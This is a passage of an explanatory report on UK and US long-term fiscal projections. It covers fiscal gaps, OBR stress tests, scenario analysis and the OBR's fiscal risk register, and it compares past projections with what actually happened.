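Projections that assume unchanged policy measure fiscal pressure better with some figures than with others. The primary deficit of 7.3 per cent of GDP in the final year is a reasonable measure, since it is the amount by which spending on present terms would exceed present taxes. The debt figure is less useful because it includes decades of accumulated borrowing and interest that no government would allow to build up. This problem is more extreme in an old CBO table, apparently from about 1999 and reproduced on a private web page called *Public Debt*. Federal outlays there reach 44.9 per cent of GDP in 2070, of which 24.5 points are programme spending and about 20 are interest. The total is a poor guide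 to America in 2070, although the 3.4-point shortfall of revenue against programme spending might have been useful to know.

The reply also assumes that stabilising debt would require somebody to act, which is only partly true in Britain. If a chancellor did nothing about tax thresholds after 2030-31, taxes would rise every year, because by default the law raises thresholds only with prices. Staying on the baseline would take repeated decisions to raise them by more than the law requires. The OBR partly accepts this point, saying that its alternative policy scenarios already include some tightening. Readers can therefore treat those scenarios as possible responses to the baseline, though each would lead to more poverty or less work, and debt would still rise in most of them.

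### Checking old projections

Anyone checking an old projection that assumed unchanged policy has to distinguish the effects of policy changes, economic shocks and assumptions that were wrong from the start.

The triple lock is an unusually clean British test, because the policy has barely changed since it began. The OBR estimates that, under the initial assumptions, it would have added £5.2 billion to annual pension spending by 2029-30, compared with raising pensions in line with earnings. The OBR now expects it to add £15.5 billion, about three times as much. The planners had based their estimate on two decades of fairly steady inflation and healthy pay growth. Inflation then became volatile and pay stagnated, and something other than earnings set the increase in eight of the first fourteen years.

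Part of this error came from shocks whose timing nobody could have predicted. But the cost of a promise to raise pensions by the highest of three rates depends on how much those rates vary, so an estimate based on calm years was bound to be too low if the calm ended. The OBR's present baseline uses data since 1990, which include many of the calm years. In 2025 it calculated that if the volatility seen since 2010-11 continued, state pension spending would eventually be 1.5 per cent of GDP higher than in its baseline.

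A longer test is possible for the United States. The old CBO table gives federal receipts and spending at ten-year intervals, in a scenario where the government saves the surpluses then projected instead of spending them or cutting taxes. Linear interpolation between 2020 and 2030 gives an implied figure for 2026, which the table below compares with the CBO's latest estimate.

| Share of GDP, 2026 | Implied by the old CBO table | CBO, February 2026 |
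|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 21.1 | 17.5 |
| Non-interest spending | 21.7 | 20.1 |
| Net interest | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Surplus (+) or deficit (−) | +0.2 | −5.8 |

The negative interest figure means that the government would by now have paid off its debt and be earning money on its assets. Definitions of receipts and GDP may have changed since the table was made, so only the larger differences are meaningful. The CBO expected the trouble to come from spending on an ageing population, but that spending has been, if anything, a little lower than projected. Most of the deterioration comes from lower revenue and from interest on debt that the CBO did not expect the government to have.

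At the start of the century, according to the Coalition on Human Needs, projected surpluses were large enough to repay the whole public debt of $3.4 trillion by 2006 if Congress passed no new tax or spending laws. That debt is now almost $31 trillion. Policy explains much of the difference. Congress cut taxes in 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025, and the financial crisis and the pandemic added a great deal of borrowing, some of it automatic and some approved by Congress. A mistaken assumption probably also contributed, since a stock-market boom had raised revenue in the late 1990s and the Congressional Budget Office could not know it would end so soon.

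American health costs grew more slowly than assumed. The Senate Budget Committee (2000) reported the CBO's projection that Social Security and the two main public health programmes would grow from about 7.5 to 17 per cent of GDP by 2040. Extra cost growth in American health care had persisted for decades but slowed abruptly in the 2000s, according to the Tax Policy Center's *How accurate are long-run budget projections* (2024), and no one knows whether the slowdown will last. The CBO now assumes that extra growth has resumed at less than its historical rate. The corresponding assumption in the British baseline accounts for the difference between final debt of 300 and 190 per cent of GDP.

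The committee warned in its summary that the long-term outlook would be unsustainable even if Congress saved every projected surplus. That warning was based on the ages of people already alive. It has held up better than the projections, and nothing since has contradicted it.

Shorter projections can be checked more systematically. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Evaluation of CBO's Past Deficit and Debt Projections* puts the average absolute error in projected deficits at 1 per cent of GDP for the budget year and 2 per cent for the sixth year. An error of 2 percentage points of GDP in the same direction every year for thirty years would put projected debt out by about 60 points, before interest. The office's *An Evaluation of CBO's Projections of Deficits and Debt* found that the baselines of 1984 to 2023 tended to overstate deficits, and debt in the longer term.

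Britain's OBR also publishes a reconciliation of each long-term baseline with the one before it. The 2024 projection, extended by two years for comparison, put debt at 294 per cent of GDP in 2075-76, and the 2026 projection puts it at 300. The increase is only about 7 points (the two debt figures are rounded), but it is the net result of much larger revisions that largely offset each other. New population figures, with fewer people and a larger share of the very old, added 71 points. Updated age profiles took off 63, partly because people now earn and pay the most tax at later ages, and partly because the OBR let the profiles affect more taxes. Debt fell by a further 39 points, mainly because of a larger planned surplus in 2030-31.

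Changes in long-term policy commitments added 45 points. Higher defence spending added 41 and lower receipts during the move to net zero added 15, while dropping a planned reform of social care charges subtracted 11. The 2024 projection correctly described policy at the time, so these 45 points do not count against it, but the revisions to population and age profiles do. Each of those revisions is far larger than the net change. The planned surplus is harder to classify because it depends on the economy and on tax and spending decisions, some of which the government has yet to carry out.

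Policy commitments can also become outdated quickly. In 2022 the OBR published a scenario in which defence spending fell to 1 per cent of GDP by the mid-2030s. Four years later its baseline put defence spending at 3.5 per cent, and the OBR no longer considered the earlier scenario plausible.

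## Fiscal gaps and the cost of waiting

A projection of debt at 300 per cent of GDP in 2075-76 is of little use to a finance minister, because no government would let debt rise that far. Economists therefore convert the projection into a fiscal gap, the permanent change in the primary balance that would bring debt to a chosen level by a chosen year. The OBR estimates Britain's gap at 3.8 per cent of GDP. If the government improved the primary balance by that much in 2031-32 and kept the improvement, debt in 2075-76 would be 95 per cent of GDP, about what it is now.

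### From a debt path to an annual saving

In the debt equation, the debt ratio grows each year by a factor F, which depends on interest and growth, and the primary balance then comes off it. With the OBR's average rates, F is 1.0058. If a government saves an extra 1 per cent of GDP in one year, debt is 1 point lower at the end of that year and 1.0058 points lower a year later. If it saves the same share every year for N years, the final debt ratio falls by:

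1 + F + F<sup>2</sup> + … + F<sup>N−1</sup> = (F<sup>N</sup> − 1) / (F − 1)

This sum is the accumulated value of saving 1 per cent of GDP a year. The gap is then:

fiscal gap = (projected debt ratio − target debt ratio) / accumulated value

Saving 1 per cent of GDP in each of the 45 years from 2031-32 to 2075-76 would lower debt by 51.2 per cent of GDP. The savings themselves account for 45 points, and avoided interest in excess of growth accounts for the rest. Projected debt is 205 points above the target, so the gap is 205 / 51.2, or 4.0 per cent of GDP.

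The OBR's own figure is slightly lower, probably because the formula undercounts the interest saved. The formula uses average rates, although the gap between interest and growth rates is widest in the early years, and it ignores interest saved within each year. Student loans complicated the earlier reconstruction of the debt path, but they do not affect this calculation because it takes the final debt ratio of 300 per cent as given.

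An adjustment of 3.8 per cent of GDP is roughly equal to receipts from onshore corporation tax, or to day-to-day departmental spending on education. It is about a third larger than the 2.9 per cent improvement the government already plans by 2030-31, and would have to be made on top of it, in a single year. The primary surplus would then be about 5 per cent of GDP, more than three times the planned surplus.

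If the aim is to return debt to its pre-financial-crisis level of around 40 per cent of GDP, the gap is 4.9 per cent of GDP. That is only 1.1 points more than for the 95 per cent target, because the government has 45 years to save the extra 55 per cent of GDP. The assumptions behind the projection affect the gap much more than the choice of target. Across the OBR's scenarios, the gap for the 95 per cent target runs from 1.1 per cent, if tax thresholds rise with prices, to 8.6 per cent, if productivity grows as slowly as it has since the financial crisis. If the primary deficit does not improve as planned and is still 1.4 per cent in 2030-31, the gap is 7.3 per cent.

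### Acting later

The OBR compares immediate action with two slower paths to the same debt ratio in 2075-76. The phased path has equal steps of about 1.5 per cent of GDP every ten years, reaching a total of about 7 per cent by the final decade. The delayed path has no adjustment until 2052-53, when the entire adjustment is made in one permanent change. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the OBR's figures.

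| Path | Final adjustment, formula (% of GDP) | Final adjustment, OBR (% of GDP) | Sum of all yearly adjustments (% of GDP) | Primary balance in 2075-76 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, from 2031-32 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 171 | −3.5 |
| Phased, in five steps | 7.5 | 7.3 | 183 | 0.0 |
| Delayed to 2052-53 | 8.0 | about 8 | 192 | about +0.7 |

Waiting until 2052-53 leaves only 24 years of saving. Saving one point a year would accumulate to 25.7 points over that period, so the required adjustment is 205 / 25.7, or 8.0 per cent, almost as much as all departmental spending on health. Acting a year earlier would reduce it to about 7.6 per cent. A year's delay therefore adds about a third of a point in the early 2050s, compared with a tenth of a point in 2031-32.

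The annual adjustment doubles mainly because the government has about half as many years to make it. The sum of the yearly adjustments rises by only about an eighth. If the interest rate equalled the growth rate, the sum would be the same on every path, and if growth were higher, waiting would reduce it. The OBR says that early action is "far less costly" than late action. On its baseline interest rates, acting early makes the annual adjustment much smaller but the total only slightly smaller.

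The last column shows a bigger problem with the comparison. After immediate action, Britain would still have a primary deficit of 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2075-76, and debt would be rising by about 4 points a year. Debt would have fallen to around 50 per cent of GDP in the mid-2050s and then nearly doubled in twenty years. That fails the OBR's test of sustainability, and taxpayers after 2076 would face a further correction of about 4 per cent of GDP. The delayed path ends with a surplus just large enough to hold debt steady. The OBR's claim that immediate action spreads the tightening evenly across generations therefore holds only for people who pay tax before the projection ends.

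Immediate action leaves more room to borrow in the middle decades, which would be valuable in a crisis. On the delayed path, debt is about 140 per cent of GDP when the adjustment begins. The phased path keeps debt between roughly 80 and 95 per cent throughout and ends with the primary budget in balance, so it comes closest to solving the problem as it arises.

### Choosing an end date and a target

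The British gap depends heavily on the year in which the calculation stops. If debt had to be back at 95 per cent by 2045-46, the formula would give a gap of 1.4 per cent of GDP. The gap rises to 2.2 per cent for 2055-56 and 3.1 per cent for 2065-66. Each extra decade brings in larger deficits, so a watchdog with a shorter horizon would report a smaller gap.

The European Commission's *Debt Sustainability Monitor 2025* (2026) publishes two indicators, S1 and S2. S1 is the permanent adjustment, made in 2027, that would bring government debt in 2070 to 60 per cent of GDP, the reference value in the EU treaties. S2, which has no end date, is the adjustment that would stabilise debt over the long term, at whatever level it settles.

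Without an end date, stabilising debt requires future primary surpluses, each divided by F once for every year that passes, to add up to today's debt. S2 is the constant improvement in the primary balance that achieves this. The calculation works only if the interest rate stays above the growth rate, because otherwise debt would level off under any constant deficit. For Britain, if the primary deficit stays at 7.3 per cent of GDP for ever after 2075-76, the gap is about 6.8 per cent of GDP instead of 4.0.

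The table shows the European Commission's current values for a selection of countries.

| Country | Projected debt in 2036 (% of GDP) | S1 (% of GDP) | S2 (% of GDP) | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 101 | 6.2 | 7.2 | High |
| Belgium | 137 | 5.9 | 7.0 | High |
| Luxembourg | 20 | 2.0 | 7.1 | High |
| Spain | 108 | 4.8 | 5.3 | Medium |
| Germany | 91 | 3.5 | 4.1 | Medium |
| France | 144 | 3.9 | 3.1 | Medium |
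| Italy | 149 | 1.6 | −1.0 | Low |
| Denmark | 14 | −2.0 | −1.0 | Low |

S2 and the debt ratio rank Italy and Luxembourg in opposite order. Italy has the highest projected debt in the EU, yet its S2 is negative, so it could loosen its budget slightly and debt would still stabilise eventually. The debt is still rising in 2036, so this result must depend on budget pressures easing later in the projection. The European Commission rates Italy as low risk in the long term but high risk over the next ten years, which S2 does not show. Luxembourg has very little debt, but the projected rise in its spending on pensions, health and long-term care makes its S2 one of the highest in the EU.

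British and EU fiscal gap estimates are only roughly comparable, partly because the OBR's baseline includes the cost of net zero and higher defence spending, while the Commission discusses long-term trends in climate and defence spending separately from its main debt projections.

The Brookings update by Alan Auerbach and William Gale estimates that keeping US debt at 99 per cent of GDP in 2056 would take permanent tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 per cent of GDP, starting in 2027. That is about $707 billion in today's economy, or 27 per cent of income tax revenue. If Congress waited until 2032, it would need 2.82 per cent, about a fifth more each year, because the savings would be spread over 25 years instead of 30.

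The American estimate is lower than the British one, partly because of its thirty-year horizon. The American adjustment would also come closer to a lasting solution, because the primary deficit stays near 2 per cent of GDP and a constant improvement would roughly remove it. Debt in 2056 would then be rising by only about half a percentage point of GDP a year. The British deficit keeps growing, so a constant improvement would be too large at first and too small later.

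Most of the range in US fiscal gap estimates comes from the choice of target and baseline. Brookings estimates a gap of only 0.77 per cent of GDP for a debt target of 150 per cent of GDP, and 2.92 per cent for holding interest payments at their previous record of 3.2 per cent of GDP. If Congress makes temporary tax cuts permanent and maintains government services, debt reaches 211 per cent of GDP in 2056, and the gap for a debt target of 99 per cent rises from 2.33 to 3.43 per cent. Auerbach and Gale's *Then and Now*, which uses an end date of 2054, put the corresponding gap at about 3.4 per cent.

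Britain has no official target level of debt. The government dropped its ceiling of 40 per cent of GDP in 2008, and later fiscal rules have mostly required debt to be falling in a particular year. The OBR says there is no consensus on the best level of debt, so it reports results for two levels. A minister who wants a smaller fiscal gap can therefore choose a higher debt target or an earlier end date without changing any economic assumptions.

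### Effects on interest rates and growth

The fiscal gap includes the interest saved on debt the government never takes on, but it assumes the same interest rate on every path. If the 2.2-point rise in interest rates in the OBR's model of savings and investment is proportional to the extra debt, the delayed path would raise rates by about half a point in the early 2050s. On debt of 140 per cent of GDP, that would eventually cost about 0.7 per cent of GDP a year. Immediate action would bring debt well below its present level for several decades and might lower rates slightly. The OBR is therefore right that its figures probably understate the benefit of acting early.

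They also leave out any harm from the adjustment itself. Brookings likewise holds projected economic performance unchanged. Receipts in Britain are about 41 per cent of GDP, so if higher taxes or spending cuts permanently reduced GDP by 1 per cent, this would cost the government about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year if its spending did not fall as well. A tightening that reduced GDP by 2 per cent would lose about a fifth of its intended effect.

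Over the longer term, the effect could reverse, because stable debt would avoid the 14 per cent loss of GDP per person in the OBR's model. The net effect therefore depends on how the government closes the gap. Josephs and Miles (2026), members of the OBR's committee, warn in their launch slides, *2026 Fiscal risks and sustainability report*, that relying mainly on tax would probably bring rising economic costs and that governments will need to combine several approaches.

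### Who should pay

The case for waiting is that future taxpayers will probably be richer. The OBR assumes that real GDP per person grows by about 1.4 per cent a year, which would make it a third higher in 2052-53 than in 2031-32. Even after an adjustment of 8 per cent of GDP, the average person in 2052-53 would have over a fifth more than in 2031-32 before any adjustment. Acting early would therefore make poorer taxpayers pay to spare richer ones later. In the OBR's model, high debt reduces GDP per person, which would weaken this argument but not defeat it. Even with the full 14 per cent loss, incomes in 2075-76 would be more than 50 per cent higher than in 2031-32.

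Waiting also shifts the cost to younger generations. Pensions and health care for people born between 1946 and 1964 account for much of the extra spending in the 2030s and 2040s, but the youngest of them will be 88 in 2052. Delaying action until then would exempt nearly all of them and leave the cost to people who were children or young workers when the projections came out.

The case for waiting also depends on the growth happening. In the OBR's lower productivity scenario, GDP per person grows by only about 0.2 per cent a year, leaving people about 4 per cent richer in 2052-53 than in 2031-32. The immediate gap in that scenario is 8.6 per cent of GDP, and the formula puts the delayed gap at nearly 20 per cent. The OBR treats this as an extreme case, because it assumes that governments do not restrain spending as growth slows. Even so, waiting would cost most if the economy did badly, when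 future taxpayers would be least able to pay. Josephs and Miles therefore warn that waiting would pass risk as well as cost to future generations.

A phased adjustment answers part of each objection. In the baseline, GDP per person grows by about 15 per cent in a decade, and each step of 1.5 per cent of GDP would take about a tenth of that growth. People now in middle age would pay something, and later, richer taxpayers would pay more. If growth disappointed, the government would already have made some of the adjustment and would know it needed to do more.

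## Stress tests, scenarios and risk registers

The estimate that Britain's fiscal gap is 3.8 per cent of GDP assumes 45 years without a recession. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Fiscal risks report* (2017) puts the chance of a recession in any five-year period at about one in two, and the chance of a financial crisis at about one in four. If these periods were independent, Britain would have about one chance in 500 of reaching 2075-76 without a recession. Watchdogs therefore test their projections against events, such as recessions, that the baseline leaves out, and some also keep a list of risks.

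### Four ways to test a projection

A sensitivity test changes one input and leaves the others alone. In 2017 the Office for Budget Responsibility calculated that if GDP and tax receipts grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for 50 years, while spending growth stayed the same, debt would end up higher by about 50 per cent of GDP. In the 2026 baseline the same slowdown adds only about eight points, mainly because spending slows along with GDP.

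A scenario changes several inputs at once, because a real event would move them together. In March 2024 the OBR modelled a conflict in the Middle East that raised wholesale energy prices by 75 per cent and disrupted supply chains. In this scenario, inflation rises sharply and a year-long recession begins about a year after the shock. Debt peaks 4.6 per cent of GDP above the baseline and is still 3.5 points above it at the end of the five-year forecast.

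A fan chart shows a forecast as a widening band instead of a single line. The band's width is based on the size of past forecasting errors, so the chart can give a probability. In March 2017 the British government expected to meet its deficit target for 2020-21 with about £26 billion to spare, or just over 1 per cent of GDP. The OBR used the record of official forecasts to put the chance of missing the target at roughly 35 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, that figure implies about a third of such forecasts are wrong by more than 3 per cent of GDP. A fan chart doesn't show what might go wrong, and it understates the danger if the future is more volatile than the years the errors come from.

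A stress test estimates what one severe but plausible set of shocks would do. It resembles a scenario, but the shocks are chosen for their severity. The OBR described its 2017 test as a "what if" analysis of a low-probability, high-impact event, and did not think the event at all likely in the short term.

### The stress test of 2017

The Office for Budget Responsibility took its shock from the Bank of England, which tests commercial banks against an imagined crisis every year. In the 2017 version, world growth slows sharply and investors demand higher returns for holding British assets. The pound falls by 30 per cent within a year, and inflation peaks at just over 5 per cent. The Bank responds by raising its interest rate to 4 per cent during a recession, whereas it cut rates in the 2008 crisis. Real GDP falls by 4.7 per cent in a year, unemployment reaches 9.5 per cent, and share prices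 fall by 45 per cent and house prices by a third.

The OBR had to add its own assumptions. It assumed that nearly all the lost output would never be recovered, which leaves real GDP in 2021-22 at 9.2 per cent below the March 2017 forecast. Rescues of private firms cost the government up to £94 billion, half as much as in the late 2000s. The government also loses £25 billion in tax cases unrelated to the recession, because such setbacks still happen during a crisis. Ministers neither stimulate the economy nor tighten the budget afterwards.

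Receipts fall short of the forecast by £24.6 billion in the first year and £68.9 billion in the fifth. Stamp duty on property is affected most. The average house price drops from £215,000 to £150,000, not far above the £125,000 at which the tax then started, so the tax on an average sale falls from £1,800 to £500. Total stamp duty is a fifth of the forecast. As a share of GDP, however, receipts rise for two years, because inflation pushes up wages, which the state taxes more heavily than profits, and because council tax and business rates hardly respond to a recession.

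Higher spending causes more of the damage. By 2021-22 it is £89.5 billion above forecast, including £65.6 billion of debt interest, to which higher interest rates and a larger debt each contribute about £30 billion. Welfare adds £15.1 billion, mostly through unemployment and benefits linked to inflation. Departmental budgets barely change in cash terms, but they rise by 1.5 per cent of GDP because the economy is smaller.

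| Share of GDP in 2021-22 | March 2017 forecast | Stress test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 37.1 | 36.9 | −0.2 |
| Total spending | 37.9 | 45.0 | +7.1 |
| Debt interest (part of spending) | 1.9 | 5.1 | +3.2 |
| Borrowing | 0.7 | 8.1 | +7.4 |
| Net debt | 79.8 | 113.7 | +33.9 |

The smaller GDP accounts for 6.8 points of the extra debt, and borrowing for nearly all the rest. The rescues add only £66 billion to debt by 2021-22, about a ninth of what the extra borrowing adds. The OBR concluded that the permanent loss of output matters more than either the recession or the bailouts, because it leaves the government with spending plans made for a larger economy.

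The government's targets at the time were to get borrowing, adjusted for the economic cycle, below 2 per cent of GDP by 2020-21 and to have debt falling as a share of GDP in that year. In the test, adjusted borrowing is 6.5 per cent of GDP, £94 billion over the limit, and debt rises by 2.2 points. But under the Charter for Budget Responsibility, the Treasury would review both targets after a significant negative shock, so a government in this position would probably have replaced the rules it had broken. Eight of Britain's nine sets of fiscal rules since 2010 aimed to get some measure of debt falling, but the OBR records that governments repeatedly loosened the rules as debt rose.

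The test's most unusual feature was its combination of high inflation and rising interest rates, which has since occurred. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, more than twice the peak in the test. Debt interest reaches £110 billion in 2021-22 in the test, and the actual bill reached about the same sum in 2025-26, although the economy was by then much larger in cash terms. The OBR had warned in 2017 that debt interest as a share of GDP was four times more sensitive to interest rates than it had been just before the financial crisis.

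### When investors lose confidence

In the 2017 test, part of the rise in interest rates comes from investors wanting a higher return for the risk of lending to Britain. The OBR returned to this risk in its 2021 *Fiscal risks report*, in a scenario called "lost investor confidence". In 2026 it cited that scenario as an example of the sudden reaction that becomes more likely the longer debt keeps rising.

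Gilt yields in the 2017 test are on average 3.4 percentage points above the forecast. As a rough estimate from the debt equation, if the average interest rate on today's debt rose by that much and growth stayed the same, the primary surplus needed to hold debt at 95 per cent of GDP would rise from about 0.6 to about 3.7 per cent of GDP. The planned surplus for 2030-31 is 1.5 per cent.

The full cost would take years to arrive, because the government pays the new rate only on debt it issues or replaces, and British government debt had an average maturity of just under 15 years in 2023-24. Some of the cost would come sooner, because the Bank of England bought large quantities of gilts after 2008 by creating deposits for commercial banks, and the interest on those deposits follows the Bank's own rate immediately.

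The government could find it harder to sell its debt than to pay the interest on it. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's 2017 stress test, gilt sales peak at £388 billion in 2018-19, or 18.5 per cent of GDP. The government also borrowed heavily in 2009-10, but the Bank of England bought so many gilts that private investors had to absorb only 2.8 per cent of GDP. In the test the Bank is selling gilts, so private investors must buy those as well as the government's new debt. The Office expected this to strain the market but did not estimate how much further yields would rise.

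Britain has already gone through the same change more slowly, without a sudden loss of confidence. In 2018-19 the government could have run a primary deficit of 1.8 per cent of GDP and kept debt stable. By 2025 the OBR calculated that keeping debt stable required a primary surplus of 1.3 per cent. Higher interest rates and slower growth caused this swing of 3.1 points, which is as large as the one in the rough calculation above.

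### Shocks and productivity over fifty years

In 2026 the OBR used similar methods on its fifty-year projection. The table shows the main results. Two of the figures are calculated from the OBR's numbers, and the rest come directly from the OBR.

| Change to the baseline | Effect on net debt in 2075-76 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Primary deficit of 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 instead of a surplus of 1.5 | about 150 higher (calculated) |
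| The same deficit, plus a major shock every nine years | about 50 higher again |
| Total factor productivity grows by 1.3 per cent a year | about 120 lower |
| The same growth, with spending constant as a share of GDP | slightly lower |
| Total factor productivity grows by 0.2 per cent a year | about 300 higher (calculated) |
| More births and fewer deaths | about 40 higher |

The starting deficit matters about three times as much as the shocks. One shock every nine years means five over the period, each adding about 10 points to debt, including interest. A government could offset all five by saving about 1 per cent of GDP every year. This assumption about shocks looks mild by recent standards. The OBR estimates that debt rose by 29 per cent of GDP in the two years to 2009-10 and by 16 per cent in the two years to 2020-21, though some of that borrowing would have happened anyway.

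In practice, shocks and persistent deficits are hard to separate. After the pandemic and the energy crisis, British governments cancelled planned tax rises and spending cuts, so the debt from each emergency remained. In 2017 the OBR had similarly assumed that booms would make up for only half the fiscal cost of recessions. Governments tend to borrow in a recession but spend the proceeds of a boom, because they don't recognise it as one at the time.

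Another scenario assumes that interest rates rise with debt. The OBR describes the resulting path as extremely steep, and the chart of these scenarios has a scale running to 1,100 per cent of GDP. No lender would finance debt that high, so the number is useful only for showing how quickly the projection stops making sense once higher debt raises the cost of borrowing.

In the baseline, total factor productivity grows by 1 per cent a year. The higher productivity scenario uses 1.3 per cent, the average for the three decades before the financial crisis, and the lower one uses 0.2 per cent, the average since. Each 0.1-point rise or fall in growth moves final debt by about 40 points. In the higher scenario, debt starts its unsustainable climb nearly 20 years later than in the baseline.

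This benefit depends almost entirely on what governments do with the extra money. In the higher scenario, public sector pay, investment and welfare rise with GDP, but all other spending grows only with prices. If governments kept total spending constant as a share of GDP, as they broadly have over the past 50 years, nearly all the improvement would disappear. If AI produced the faster growth, some of the gain might go to profits instead of wages, which are taxed more heavily. The OBR examines this possibility separately.

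The lower scenario assumes that governments do not restrain spending. In an earlier version, based on its 2024 projections, the OBR assumed productivity growth of 0.5 per cent a year and projected debt of 647 per cent of GDP by 2073-74. Neither spending assumption is a forecast, and together they exaggerate the effect of productivity alone.

The population scenario, with more births and longer lives, has about 9 million more people than the baseline by 2075-76, yet debt is higher. The extra children need schools first, and later the larger number of old people need pensions and health care.

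### What goes into the register

A stress test covers one bad combination of events, while a risk register is meant to list all the important risks. For its first register, in 2017, the Office for Budget Responsibility looked for specific shocks or pressures that could push the public finances off its five-year forecast or make them unsustainable over 50 years. It concentrated on risks that would worsen the public finances, because these are harder for governments to deal with and, on past evidence, happen more often. For each risk, it asked whether the cost would come at once or build up, whether government action could influence the risk, and whether the risk was likely to occur alongside others.

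The OBR rated likelihood in five bands: very low (under 10 per cent), low (10 to 40), medium (40 to 60), high (60 to 90) and very high (over 90). It rated impact by the effect on net debt, with under 1 per cent of GDP as low, 1 to 10 per cent as medium and anything larger as high. A typical recession was rated medium for likelihood and high for impact, at about 14 per cent of GDP over five years. An average financial crisis was less likely but would cost more than 20 per cent of GDP.

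The OBR would have liked to rank every risk by its cost multiplied by its probability, but it thought this would give a false impression of precision. Its figures do allow the calculation for the two largest risks, giving about 7 per cent of GDP for a recession (half of 14) and about 5 per cent for a financial crisis (a quarter of 20). There is little evidence on which to base it for rare or new risks. The probability bands also hide large differences in likelihood, since the lowest covers both a one-in-eleven chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance. The OBR remarked that a 5 per cent chance sounds acceptable for losing a court case but not for a nuclear accident.

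Few of the 2017 ratings were higher than medium. The OBR's forecast already includes whatever it thinks more likely than not, so the economic risks it leaves out are by definition less likely. Policy risks are the exception, because the OBR has to base its forecast on what the government says it will do. Fuel duty was supposed to rise with inflation every year, but governments had cancelled or postponed the rise every year since 2010. The OBR had to keep the rises in its forecast, but it rated their cancellation very likely.

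To record what governments do about a risk, the OBR started from Treasury guidance, which lists four options: tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to the private sector or terminate the activity that causes it. Each chapter of the 2017 report ended with issues for the government to address. The total was 50 in the report but 57 in the Office for Budget Responsibility's *July 2017 Fiscal risks report presentation slides* (2017). HM Treasury (2018) responded to all 57 and named the ministry or agency responsible for each.

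The first register followed the structure of the budget, with chapters on revenue, spending, the balance sheet and debt interest alongside the wider economy. In 2023 the OBR rearranged it under the headings of shocks, policy risks and long-term trends, which it kept in 2025. This makes it easier to see which risks come from government decisions. Recent editions also describe what the government has done about each risk since the previous update.

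The OBR reported that, of the 50 risks in its 2025 register, 12 had increased since 2023, 20 had not changed, nine had decreased, three were new, one was resolved and 11 had crystallised (the event had happened) but remained active. These figures add up to 56, apparently because some risks have separate ratings for the medium and long term. The worsening risks tended to be larger than those that had eased. About 60 per cent of the risks that had increased, crystallised or joined the list, and that the OBR could quantify, had a medium or high impact, while 70 per cent of those that had eased had a low impact.

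### Two entries over time

One entry in the 2023 register concerned full expensing, a tax relief that lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment from their taxable profits at once. The government had introduced it as a temporary measure and said it wanted to make it permanent, but had not included the cost of doing so in its plans. In November 2023 it made the relief permanent, and the OBR added a cost of 0.3 per cent of GDP to its forecast. The entry closed because the cost was now being incurred. The government had done nothing to reduce that cost, so it would be a mistake to count the closed entry as a success.

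The narrowing of the tax base has been on the list since the first edition. In 2017 the OBR warned that policy had made income tax and stamp duty depend on fewer people, so receipts could fall sharply if a small group earned less or moved abroad. The freeze on tax thresholds has since broadened the base, and by 2028-29 it will have brought 4.2 million more people into income tax. But governments also chose new measures aimed at the rich. In its 2025 report the OBR estimated that changes to the tax treatment of residents with a permanent home abroad would raise up to £13.1 billion in one year, mostly from fewer than 10,000 people, or something like £1 million each. That year the OBR still described reliance on a small and mobile group of taxpayers as a growing risk.

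### Covid-19 as a test

The 2017 chart of medium-term risks has 20 entries, ranging from a typical recession to lower prices for expensive houses, but does not include a pandemic. That year's stress test scenario began in financial markets. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)'s *Fiscal risks report* (2019), published less than a year before Covid-19 arrived, used the International Monetary Fund's scenarios for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal for the next test. The accountancy body ICAEW's summary, *Fiscal risks report 2019* (2019), lists the OBR report's main subjects as the economy, the financial sector, revenue, spending, the balance sheet, debt interest, policy and climate change.

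The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Overview July 2019 Fiscal risks report* (2019) rightly repeated the general warning that the biggest and most frequent peacetime risks to the public finances come from the economy. Anyone who took that seriously would have expected a severe recession eventually, but not one caused by governments closing shops and schools.

The 2017 stress test put debt 16.4 per cent of GDP above the forecast after two years, close to the 16-point rise in the actual ratio between 2018-19 and 2020-21. The resemblance is partly luck, since the first figure is measured against a forecast and the second is a rise over time. In the test, ministers do nothing and debt interest causes most of the extra spending, whereas in the pandemic the government spent more than £300 billion on support. Borrowing reached 15 per cent of GDP in 2020-21, nearly twice the highest figure in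 the test. The OBR had acknowledged in 2017 that a real government would change its policies in response to events. Leaving out that response made the test easier to interpret but excluded what turned out to be the largest cost.

The OBR's later reports treat the pandemic as part of a pattern. In 2023 the OBR counted three major shocks in three years: the pandemic, the energy crisis and the sudden rise in interest rates. In 2025 it wrote of larger and more frequent global shocks, and in 2026 it assumed a major one every nine years without specifying the cause. Assuming unspecified shocks is a reasonable response to having missed a pandemic, because a government can keep debt low without knowing which emergency will require the money. Other preparations, such as stocks of protective equipment or a scheme for paying people who cannot work, depend on anticipating the particular emergency.

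The OBR did better with its 2022 stress test, which combined a trade war, higher defence spending and cyber-attacks. It had presented this combination as unlikely, but by 2025 it said all three had "materialised in some form". Some matched the scale of the test much more closely than others. The imagined cyber-attack disables critical infrastructure and adds 1.1 per cent of GDP, or about £30 billion, to borrowing. The real attacks the OBR lists include one that cost the retailer Marks & Spencer about £300 million and another that cost the tax authority £47 million. Defence is the closest match, given the commitment to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on it.

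### Risks that strike together

A register lists risks one by one, but they often occur together. In 2017 the Office for Budget Responsibility noted that every British recession had coincided with falling real house prices. A fall in the pound can raise inflation, interest rates and the cost of pensions at the same time. The debt from one shock also makes the next more expensive. The pandemic added 16 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates eventually costs the government a further 0.16 per cent of GDP a year. Rates began to rise within two years.

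Unrelated risks can also add up. Eleven of the 50 entries, or about one in five, crystallised in the two years to 2025. At that rate, there would be a more than 90 per cent chance of at least one of ten independent risks crystallising within two years, even though each one on its own would be unlikely to. In 2017 the Office for Budget Responsibility showed how a combination of risks could use up the government's £26 billion margin against its deficit target. Growth only 0.3 percentage points a year lower would take half of it, and a few of the smaller risks in the report would take the rest.

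### Entries that become routine

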